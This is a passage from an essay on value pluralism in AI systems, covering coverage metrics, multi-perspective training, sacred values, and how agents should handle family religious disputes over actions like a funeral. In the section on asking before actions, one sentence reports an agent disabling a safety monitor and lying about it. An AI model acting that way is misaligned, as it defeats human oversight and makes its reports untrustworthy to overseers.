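coverage = (number of viewpoints covered) / (number of viewpoints found),

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the supporters of stricter laws, about 61 percent of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5 percent would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66.

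The eight models averaged 0.39, and the best, DeepSeek V3, scored 0.41. So on a typical question, more than half the viewpoints were held by people who did not feel mostly represented. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The brevity criticized in the manifesto may also be part of the explanation, since an answer that gives every view one sentence can leave most readers feeling that it doesn't represent theirs well.

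An answer can also seem neutral while leaving most views out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings from an earlier study of political slant, using the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies shared. People tended to rate the models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). With only seven models, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size. Still, a vague centrist answer may well avoid offending people by leaving out most of their views.

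Poole-Dayan and colleagues' human ratings do not show how well current models do, because all eight models rated date from 2025 or earlier and the project page still lists no others. The team also built a cheaper test in which a language model predicts people's ratings. It ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Other research suggests what raises and lowers coverage. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that ordinary alignment training already produces longer answers that combine information from several answers the model would have given before that training. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measures coverage by splitting crowd responses into separate claims and checking how many of them a model's answer includes. It reports that models covered fewer views once the user revealed a belief. A user who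 mentions that she is Catholic may therefore hear less about what other people think, even if she wanted to know.

An answer can also mention every consideration without presenting any complete view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives (2026)* compared reviews written by models with those written by people. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 to write as various people, it mentioned 98 percent of the topics human reviewers had raised. All the models were considerably worse at reproducing whole perspectives. Similarly, an answer about assisted dying could mention autonomy, suffering and the sanctity of life without stating a position that any believer would recognize.

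### Training a model to give several perspectives

Developers can also train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, taught small models to give several perspectives without anyone asking for them. Their method has four steps:

1. **Gathering views.** They began with ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on about 31,000 social situations. An AI wrote these perspectives and people later reviewed them. They removed near-duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until each situation had at least five.
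2. **Matching.** They trained a small network to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The software pairs a perspective in the answer with one on the reference list only if each is the other's best match and their similarity is above a threshold. It then sets both aside, so one sentence can't earn credit for two views. It also masks frequent words from the question, which make different views look alike.
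3. **Rewarding.** The reward is a × (share of reference views matched) + b × (share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct) + a small bonus for correct format. Coverage can earn up to 1.5 points, distinctness 0.3 and format 0.2.
4. **Adjusting the model.** The model writes several answers to each question, and training shifts it toward those that earn more than the group's average.

The trained model lists named perspectives and then summarizes them for the user. Fu and colleagues tested it on held-out situations from their own dataset. Another model estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well each answer expressed the reference views. They also used an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test with an automated judge, so those scores cannot be compared with the human ratings. In the table, "prompted" means the researchers explicitly asked the model for several perspectives.

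| System | Match with reference views | Adjusted OvertonScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | **47.2** | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | **0.441** |

On the researchers' own data, a model with 3 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-5.4. On questions from other sources, GPT-5.4 did best, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than Modular Pluralism, the system that consults a separate small model for each community. Part of the small models' lead on the researchers' data probably comes from learning how ValuePrism's perspectives are worded. But the trained 8-billion-parameter model had learned more than the wording, since it came close to GPT-5.4 on the questions from other sources.

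The reward for distinctness was necessary. Without it, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, because extra text raised the chance of matching another reference view. But when the researchers weighted distinctness as heavily as coverage, the match with reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five views. Removing one-to-one matching lowered that score even more, to 39.4.

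### Who decides which views are reasonable

Training and testing both require a list of views that a good answer should include, and that list must leave out views that people don't support. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage, the share of people's views that an answer includes, with validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually support. If people hold five views on a question, and an answer gives eight views that include four of those five, its coverage is 80 percent but its validity is 50 percent. Invented views are a realistic danger, because *PERSPECTRA (2026)* found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a set of arguments contains. Models also misread concessions, so a model might list a writer who grants one point to the other side as a supporter of that side.

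Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, broad public support can be enough to make a view reasonable. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, the participants' votes determined the viewpoints. About 60 people answered each question, so a view held by 5 percent of them had about three supporters. A religion with one follower per thousand Americans would usually have had no followers among them.

Fu and colleagues got the views they used from an AI and acknowledge that the data may favor the values of majority groups. A writer for The Gospel Coalition would rely on each religion's top scholars, who know its doctrines better but may leave out its dissenters. For the models people use every day, the companies decide which views to include. Popularity alone can't be the standard, because it would once have made slavery a reasonable position. Someone has to choose and defend any further restriction.

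Wu and Bodhwani note that the result depends on who proposes the views, who judges them and how disagreements among the judges are resolved. None of the studies on Overton pluralism that met their criteria used a particular subgroup, such as the members of one religion, as its reference. Automated judges need checking against people, especially on views unfamiliar to the judge.

### What balanced answers do to users

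Sorensen and colleagues cite two experiments from 2023 in which one-sided AI answers influenced people. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT, then asked them whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both conclusions on different occasions, and participants tended to follow whichever advice they saw, although most said they would have judged the same way without it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate about social media. Its suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. These results support the worry about hidden choices, but they do not show how people respond to a balanced answer.

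Older research on balanced information, which did not involve AI, has mixed results. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two supposed studies with opposite findings. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and reported holding its original view more strongly. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found no such backlash. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together, which is a failure only if the goal is agreement.

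The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the benefits and harms of each treatment without recommending one. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies found that these aids leave patients better informed and probably more likely to choose the option that fits their own values.

A chatbot describing religious disagreement to a believer differs from a doctor describing treatments to a patient, because treatments have outcomes that doctors can measure and a patient who picks one does not risk leaving her community. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked whether an answer represented people, but did not measure whether it changed their views, trust in the model or later decisions. A believer who hears about three alternatives every time she asks about her faith may come to understand it better, or may start to see it as one option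 among several. None of these experiments tested which is more likely.

### When a list of views misleads or doesn't help

An AI can make a settled question look open by listing two sides. Derek Koehler showed this effect in 2016 by telling participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who did distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts agreed and questions on which they were divided, even though they could see the numbers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models present the support for each answer alongside the answer itself, but Koehler's result implies that this will only partly correct the impression that the question is open.

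An AI should therefore state established facts, such as the cause of AIDS, as facts. Some religious questions are also factual, but they need more care. Geologists are clear that no flood covered the whole Earth in Noah's time. The AI can say so and then explain that some believers read the story as history and others do not. The resurrection is different because people also disagree about whether historical evidence could ever establish a miracle.

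The opposite complaint, on moral questions, is that listing views is evasive. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda of its own. Replying that people disagree and everyone must decide for themselves is hardly better than refusing. Under Anthropic's constitution, being deliberately vague to avoid controversy is also a failure of honesty.

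A more useful reply explains what the disagreement depends on. For assisted dying, the AI would ask whether people's lives are theirs to end, whether helping someone die differs morally from withdrawing treatment, and whether legalization puts pressure on ill and disabled people. The last question is partly empirical, so the AI can report what has happened where assisted dying is legal. The user can then see which answers she accepts and what view they support.

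Even this may not help someone in distress. A bereaved child who asks where her grandmother is now does not want a survey of beliefs about the afterlife. The model can respond to her grief, ask what her family believes, and leave other religions aside until she asks about them. Anthropic similarly allows for people with a serious diagnosis, who may want to talk about it without hearing their odds. The model can do this for the child and still be honest, as long as it doesn't present one doctrine as established fact and tells her the truth if she asks whether everyone believes it. If the person asking about assisted dying seems to be at risk of suicide, helping them stay safe comes before explaining the debate.

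The hardest objection to answer is that the AI still chooses which views to list. *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, an article in TechRadar, calls it "naive or disingenuous" to imply that the "important context" a model adds can be separated from controversy. Even if the AI leaves nothing out, it decides which view comes first and how many separate views to count. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when each view gets equal weight, splitting one view into two can increase its influence, even though nobody's opinion has changed. If an answer presents three Christian positions on assisted dying and one Buddhist position, readers may think all Buddhists agree.

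Supporters can reply that a list is much easier to inspect than a blend. A Buddhist reading the list can see what is missing and ask for it, but readers who know nothing about Buddhism can't, and they depend on the list most.

### Asking and stopping before an action

An AI can describe burial and cremation even-handedly, but an agent told to book the funeral has to choose one, ask which to book, or stop. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system must choose an action. If the agent asks or stops instead, people see the conflict before anyone has settled it.

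Companies already ask for this in general terms. OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. OpenAI also wanted models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and to take no action when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Mowshowitz reports that under the 2026 revision, the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Anthropic says in its constitution that pausing can waste a lot of time during a long task, but is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

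What the agent asks matters as much as when it asks. It should explain that some relatives' religion requires burial and others' requires cremation, that cremation can't be reversed, and whether the dead man left instructions. It should also give the deadline and say what it will do if nobody replies. Just asking "Shall I go ahead with the cremation?" would not expose the conflict. Asking is clearly worth the trouble here. In the earlier calculation, asking was better than guessing whenever the loss from asking, c, was less than p(1 + L). If the loss is 20 for a wrong rite and 0.05 for asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong, p, is above about a quarter of 1 percent.

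The agent must also ask the right person. The relative who hired it may already know about the conflict and simply confirm the cremation. Unless the agent knows that this relative has the right to decide, it should ask whoever does to confirm, and suggest telling the other side before it books anything.

Stopping can also favor one side, because delay works against a side that requires a prompt burial. While it waits, the agent can take steps that favor neither side, such as getting prices for both rites and finding out how long the funeral home can hold off. It should also tell the family that it has stopped and why, because they may otherwise assume the arrangements are going ahead.

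An agent that asks about everything will soon get careless answers. If the dinner agent checks every ingredient with the host, the host will start approving messages without reading them, and may miss the one about gelatin made from pork. The agent should save its questions for choices that it can't easily undo or that would break someone's religious rules.

Developers also can't assume that an agent will stop because its instructions say so. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account in October 2026, an agent disabled a safety monitor and then lied about it. For something as final as a cremation, it is safer for the booking system itself to require approval from a person with the legal right to decide.

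## Whether rival values can be traded against each other

An agent that stops before booking a funeral may still look for a compromise to suggest to the family. If it does this by adding up scores, it assumes that a gain under one value system can make up for a loss under another. The choice of prayer room changed when one group doubled its scores, so the scores need a shared unit before they can be added. Some philosophers doubt that such a unit exists, and some believers object to looking for one.

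### No common unit, or no ranking

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive comparison between them is true, such as that one is better or that they are equally good. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but some incommensurable things can be compared. For example, no unit measures both justice and mercy, yet a policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy in not writing a parking ticket.

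Chang adds that things can be compared only in some respect. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, for example. Likewise, the question of which funeral is better has no answer until someone says whether "better" means following the dead man's wishes, obeying God or sparing the relatives pain. The two sides of the family could agree on all three comparisons and still disagree about which one the choice should be based on.

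The philosopher Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" for the stronger idea that neither option is better and the two are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The same is true for a relative who is torn between burial and cremation and stays torn when the funeral home offers a nicer chapel for one of them.

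However, people can be torn for other reasons. Perhaps the dead man cared about both his mother's religion and his wife's, and nobody knows which mattered more to him. This is uncertainty about the right weights, and a letter he left could resolve it. If the rites are incomparable, no letter would help, because there is no correct weight to discover. Some philosophers instead attribute the difficulty to vague language, since "at least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, "on a par", which she thinks holds between Mozart's creativity and Michelangelo's. Raz's argument can't settle this dispute, because a torn person behaves in much the same way on every account. A developer still needs to know which account is true, because gathering information or averaging over the possible weights makes sense under uncertainty,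 but not if the options are incomparable and there are no correct weights to estimate.

### Variance normalization

The best-developed method for combining values without a common unit comes from work on moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) starts from the fact that a moral theory's scores have no natural scale. A theory may imply that the gap in score between two acts is twice the gap between two others. Multiplying all its scores by ten doesn't change that ratio, so the theory doesn't determine how its gaps compare with another theory's.

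Something that two theories both value may not give them a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. The utilitarian counts a gain of 9. A prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length counts √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the drug gave a 64-year-old the same nine years, the prioritarian would count √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit would equal between 16 and 17 utilitarian units. The exchange rate therefore depends on whose life the drug extends. Two religions that both value saving lives could have the same problem.

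MacAskill and colleagues therefore stop looking for the true exchange rate in such cases and try to give each theory equal influence, in proportion to its weight. Let m_i be the mean of value system i's scores over the available options, and s_i their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The normalized score of option y is

z_i(y) = (u_i(y) − m_i) / s_i.

The agent then picks the option y with the highest sum of w_i × z_i(y). This method is called variance normalization because every system's normalized scores have the same variance.

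They equalize the spread because a theory that scores every option alike has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from scoring them alike. They also report a proof that only this method makes a small increase in a theory's weight worth the same for every theory, judged by that theory's own standards. The proof assumes that nobody knows in advance how the weight will be divided.

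Suppose an agent can serve only one dish at a feast. Value system A forbids fish and meat and treats all other dishes equally. Value system B strongly favors lamb on this day and slightly favors biryani. Each system's scores for the dishes are invented, and B uses much larger numbers than A. Each system has a weight of 0.5.

| Dish | A's score | B's score | A normalized | B normalized | Weighted total |
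|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.17 |
| Vegetable biryani | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grilled fish | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.83 |
| Roast lamb | 0 | 1,000 | −1.00 | 1.72 | **0.36** |

B's large numbers no longer give it an advantage, but lamb wins even though A forbids it. If the agent had stretched both sets of scores to run from 0 to 100, biryani would have won by 55 to 50. MacAskill and colleagues reject this simpler method because it gives too much power to theories that sort everything into permitted and forbidden. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Stretching the scores makes a lie as bad as that outcome, so she must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Defenders of variance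 normalization favor it partly because it reduces the power of such bans, but someone who keeps a food law may see that as a reason to reject it.

#### What the method assumes

Trading values against each other requires the gaps between scores to be meaningful. A's scores of 10 and 0 are only labels for "permitted" and "forbidden", but normalization gives the gap between them a definite size, which a strong preference in B can outweigh.

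As with the Borda count, adding a near-copy of an option can change the winner. If the agent lists two lamb recipes that each system scores equally, the means and spreads change, and biryani beats lamb by 0.28 to 0.20. MacAskill and colleagues address this by giving each option a size, so that the two recipes share the size of one dish, but someone still has to decide what counts as a near-copy. They also tentatively prefer to normalize over only the options in the decision at hand, because nobody could list every conceivable option.

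This choice gives each value system the same spread of scores in every decision. B's normalized scores would be the same whether its members liked lamb a little or considered serving it the most important act of their religious year. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that when two theories really are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake. That is a reasonable answer about theories, but a host can often tell whether a guest has a mild preference or is following their conscience. However, MacAskill and colleagues concede that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Since a developer can be unfair to people, the case for equal influence may be stronger for communities than for the theories it was designed for.

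Like the moral parliament, variance normalization also has trouble with repeated decisions, as Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. An agent that plans a year of shared meals one at a time could leave both A and B worse off by their own standards.

### Prohibitions without a score

A person who keeps an absolute dietary prohibition may rank every permitted dish above every forbidden one and deny that any number describes the gap. Giving a violation a finite score implies that a large enough benefit elsewhere would justify it, which this person denies.

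Scoring a prohibited act at minus infinity is no better, because the mean and standard deviation are then undefined and the agent can't normalize the scores. Without normalization, any positive weight on the prohibition, however small, decides the choice unless a second prohibition rules out the alternative. MacAskill and colleagues make this point with the example of a man who can save ten lives by telling a lie. If he gives some credence to an absolute ban on lying, he should also give some to the view that letting the ten die is absolutely wrong. Both choices then have an expected value of minus infinity.

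MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating such a theory as only a ranking of the options and using the Borda count. This avoids inventing distances between options, but the prohibition still becomes one consideration among others. In the feast example, if ties count as neither above nor below, the agent serves biryani when A has more than a third of the weight and lamb when A has less. A's members would be right to object that their law still applies when they make up a smaller share of the guests.

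Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, find the same fault in ordinary AI training. A single reward allows values to compensate for one another, so a high score on helpfulness can hide a serious violation of another value. They want developers to apply hard priorities as constraints before adding up any scores. An agent that did this at the feast would rule out fish and lamb, then choose biryani based on B's preferences.

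Treating A's law as a constraint is clearly better, but it works only if some option satisfies every constraint. If B's religion requires lamb on this day, no single dish will work, and the funeral has the same problem. This approach also gives every group a reason to call its preferences absolute, so a developer needs some evidence about which ones are.

### Offering a price for something sacred

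Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to exchange it for money or comfort. In laboratory experiments, the participants, mostly American students, became angry at such exchanges but often gave way when the stakes rose. Some researchers concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea on people in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

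All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers classed some of them as moral absolutists because they rejected a trade however much it would benefit their people. Forty-six percent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Fifty-four percent of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

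Each participant then read one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. The basic deal required a painful concession, such as Israel's withdrawal from 99 percent of the West Bank. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side.

| Participants | What their side gives up | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
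| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | The right of return | $1 billion a year from the United States and the European Union for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced opposition among people who had only a strong preference, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violence among the absolutists. Versions of the deals that offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money also made the absolutists angrier.

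The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by nearly half, and the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. Participants did not think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so they were not simply expecting a better outcome.

Ginges and colleagues explain both results by a moral rule against measuring sacred things on the scale of ordinary benefits. Offering money draws attention to that measurement, and larger offers draw more. When the other side also gives up something sacred, the losses are of the same kind and the exchange seems fairer. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in a 2006 interview that Israel should first apologize for 1948 and that negotiation over the right of return could follow.

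A sacred value does not have infinite worth, and refusing to trade it in one case does not make it incomparable with everything. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, Chang gives the case of a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end a friendship. Whether a true friend must refuse is a separate question from whether the friendship and the money can be ranked, because she could refuse on the grounds that the friendship is worth more.

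Later studies found similar reactions elsewhere. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) found that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear program as sacred, and that offers of money made them disapprove more of a deal to end it. This suggests that a value doesn't have to be ancient or religious to become sacred. In a larger online study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. They presented some participants with a deal that included $40 billion in aid, and others with a deal that threatened more sanctions if Iran refused.

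Among the 14 percent of participants who held nuclear energy sacred, the promise and the threat, taken together, lowered approval and raised expected anger. Among the 13 percent who held nuclear weapons sacred, the offers made no measurable difference. Dehghani and colleagues infer that a sacred value may work differently from issue to issue. The evidence for this is weak, because only 75 people held the weapons sacred and a direct comparison of the two experiments found no statistically significant difference in the effect.

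In an essay for the Library of Social Science (2016), Scott Atran, who worked on all these studies, extends the list of populations to Indonesians, Indians and Afghans. The same few researchers did much of this work, the deals were hypothetical, and several of the tests were lenient because they checked only for a change in the predicted direction. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that an agent should not try to win over the losing side of a family dispute about cremation by pointing out that cremation is cheaper and the savings could pay for a scholarship.

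Letting everyone inspect the calculation may not be enough to make blending by weights fair. A relative who sees that the agent gave her religious duty 30 points, against 45 for convenience, may be more offended by the comparison than by the result. A symbolic concession might help, and *Reframing Sacred Values* discusses how changing how a dispute is framed can make compromise possible. But the agent has no sacred value to give up, so the other relatives would have to make the concession by offering one of theirs.

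### Does a mixture lie outside both religions?

In *The Manifold of the Absolute*, Arthur Juliani (2026) raises a different objection to mixing religions, that the result belongs to neither. He borrows his argument from the variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The decoder turns a short list of numbers into something complex, such as an image, and the encoder recovers the numbers from the image.

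In Juliani's analogy, the short list stands for a single divine source. Each religion is a decoder that turns this source into scriptures, rites and laws, while prayer and meditation are the encoder that leads back. All possible religious practices form a vast space, and the valid practices of one religion lie on a thin, curved surface within it, called a manifold. Let x_A be a practice on the Christian surface and x_B one on the Hindu surface. A mixture is then

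x_mix = α × x_A + (1 − α) × x_B, with α between 0 and 1.

This mixture lies on the straight line between the two practices. Juliani argues that every such mixture misses both surfaces because they are curved and do not meet. Similarly, averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure instead of a third scene. More seriously, no decoder produced the mixture, so no encoder can reliably trace it back to the source. His example is "Christian yoga", in which people recite Christian prayers while holding Hindu postures.

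The argument assumes that practices have coordinates that can be averaged, that each religion is coherent enough to form a thin surface, and that these surfaces do not meet. For the last assumption, Juliani cites a theorem that low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space generically miss each other, meaning that exceptions are rare among all possible surfaces. But religions that grew up as neighbors and copied from each other are not a random selection of surfaces, so they may be among the exceptions.

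The conclusion can fail even when the surfaces are separate and curved. For example, a circle of radius 1 centered on (0, 0) never touches a circle of radius 1 centered on (4, 0). But the midpoint of (−1, 0) on the first circle and (3, 0) on the second is (1, 0), which is also on the first circle.

Juliani says he is offering an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. He also limits it to religions with strong contemplative traditions, and says it does not naturally fit rabbinic Judaism, Confucianism or indigenous religions, where law, ritual or community matters more. The conflicts over the menu and the funeral are of this legal and ritual kind. The argument also leaves out meals that several religions already permit, which can be found without averaging anything.

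People do live by mixed traditions. In São Luís, worshippers combined Catholic and African elements in baptism and in the Mass for the dead, and the Unity Sect in Taiwan built a religion out of several others. Juliani considers a more contested case, Sikhism. Outsiders often describe it as a synthesis of Hinduism and Islam, but Sikhs hold that Guru Nanak received a distinct revelation. Juliani accepts their view and concludes that a successful synthesis is always a new decoder, with its own surface. He also treats a borrowed technique as a modification of the religion that adopts it.

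These replies make the theory very hard to refute, because any mixture that fails can be said to lie outside both religions, and any that succeeds can be called a new one. But they usefully point out that a new tradition has members who teach it, correct it and raise children in it. When an AI averages Christian and Hindu advice for one user, the result has no such community, and a Christian and a Hindu may both fail to recognize it. Someone would have to ask them, because the geometry cannot show whether they would recognize it.

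### Testing a particular conflict

Whether scores suit a conflict depends on whether the people involved would accept any exchange and whether they consider the proposed compromise permissible.

Researchers can test whether people will trade a value by using Dehghani and colleagues' question, which asks whether they would give something up if the benefits were great enough or would refuse however great the benefits. Some people will choose the second answer only to bargain, so researchers can also show different people different offers, some practical and some in which the other side gives up something it holds sacred. If opposition falls as the practical offer grows, people have a strong preference that a score can represent, but if opposition rises, a score misdescribes what they value. Developers should do this research well in advance and not try out offers on a grieving family.

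The second test has to concern the actual compromise, in this case cremating the dead man and burying his ashes. A Catholic relative may well accept this, because the Catholic Church has allowed cremation since 1963 and wants the ashes kept in a sacred place. A Muslim relative would not, because Islamic law forbids cremation. Hindu relatives may object to the burial, since many Hindus immerse the ashes in a river. An agent that scored the plan as half of each rite would miss these differences.

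The two tests can give different results. A Jain guest may refuse to eat meat whatever she is offered in exchange but happily accept a vegetable dish, so the agent can respect her rule without trading it for anything. A relative may agree to a cremation to avoid a family dispute while still believing that her religion forbids it. The agent can act on her consent if the person with the right to decide also agrees, but it should not tell the family that her religion allows cremation. If the relatives refuse every exchange and recognize none of the compromises, adjusting the weights will not produce a plan they can all accept.

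## Whether one AI must be consistent across settings

An AI that defers by context will give different answers to the relatives planning the funeral if each asks what their religion requires. It tells a Catholic that her church permits cremation and tells her Muslim cousin that Islamic law forbids it. Someone comparing the two replies might complain that the AI affirms a duty in one conversation and denies it in the other. Much of the case for deferring depends on whether this complaint is fair.

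Two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, and these two can. The AI would contradict itself if it dropped the qualifications and told one relative that cremation is wrong and the other that it is not, stating each as its own view. It would then have told one of them something false, even if the relatives never spoke to each other.

Hypocrisy means professing a standard that one does not hold or follow, often to win approval. An AI comes close to hypocrisy if it tells a Muslim user how much fasting matters to it and then joins an atheist in mocking the fast. A useful check is whether each reply would still be honest if both users read both replies, and the two answers about cremation pass it.

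A speaker's role can explain large differences in what they say. A court interpreter may say "I did it" for one witness and "I never touched it" for the next. Nobody accuses her of lying, because everyone in the room knows whose words she is speaking. If the listeners did not know she was an interpreter, she would mislead them.

Consistency also has practical value. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that trusting a person or an AI means being able to predict from one choice roughly how they would make another. On their view, no one could trust an agent whose choices did not fit together, even if each choice was reasonable.

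### Majorities that contradict themselves

Blending can produce inconsistency too, although critics usually raise inconsistency as an objection to deferring. Suppose three judges of a religious court have to decide whether a dead man's religion required his burial. They consider whether he still belonged to the religion when he died and whether the religion requires burial. His burial was required only if both are true.

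| | p: he belonged | q: the religion requires burial | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each person, give everyone the same influence, and settle every proposition by the same rule, based only on people's opinions on that proposition. No such procedure always gives complete and consistent verdicts on linked propositions like these. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but it concerns judgments about what is true or required rather than rankings.

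The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on p and q and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. Under the first procedure the court finds that the religion required burial, and under the second it finds that it did not, so whoever picks the procedure decides the case.

List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the problem disappears if the judges can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. The majority then agrees with the judge in the middle, who is consistent. The three judges above cannot be lined up this way. People who differ only in how strict they are might form such a line, but members of several religions probably would not.

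Preference training can have the same problem, because it amounts to a majority vote when there are two possible answers. A model that learned from these three judges, one question at a time, could tell a user that the man belonged to the religion, that the religion requires burial, and that it did not require his burial. A model that answers every question from one tradition avoids this if the tradition is itself consistent. So requiring consistency counts against some kinds of blending as well as some kinds of deferring.

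### A marriage that no school accepts

Muslim jurists have argued for centuries about a closely related problem called talfiq, the mixing of different schools' rulings. The standard example is a marriage. Masjid DS's *Marriage Without a Guardian According to the Ḥanafī Madhhab* explains that Hanafi jurists let an adult woman marry without a guardian, while the other three Sunni schools generally require one. Hanafi jurists require witnesses at the contract itself, but Maliki jurists require only that witnesses attest to the marriage before the couple consummate it.

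| | No guardian | No witnesses at the contract | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi school | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Maliki school | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Taking the lenient ruling each time | Valid | Valid | **Valid** |

A couple who follow the lenient ruling on each point can cite a respected authority for each choice, but both authorities would consider them unmarried. IslamQA's *Conditions of Marriage* says that no scholar accepts a marriage contract that lacks both a guardian and two witnesses. As with the judges, the problem comes from settling linked questions separately, though here no majority vote is involved.

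Opponents of talfiq argue that the jurists who made these rulings never endorsed the combination, so a person who relies on it is following none of them. They also fear that people will pick the easiest rule from every school and so obey only their own wishes. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi reported a rule that Muslims may move between schools as long as they do not combine rulings to produce something like this marriage.

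Supporters reply that the earliest Muslims asked whichever scholar they could find, and nobody told them to check that the answers came from one system. Some also see combining schools as a way to deal with new problems. Jamaludin and Buang (2017) note in *Analisis Pandangan Golongan yang Menyokong dan Menentang Penggunaan Talfīq dalam Perundangan Islam* that contemporary scholars combine the schools' views on questions of worship, commerce, family and crime that earlier jurists never discussed. Twentieth-century reformers in Egypt and elsewhere also drew on several schools when they rewrote family law.

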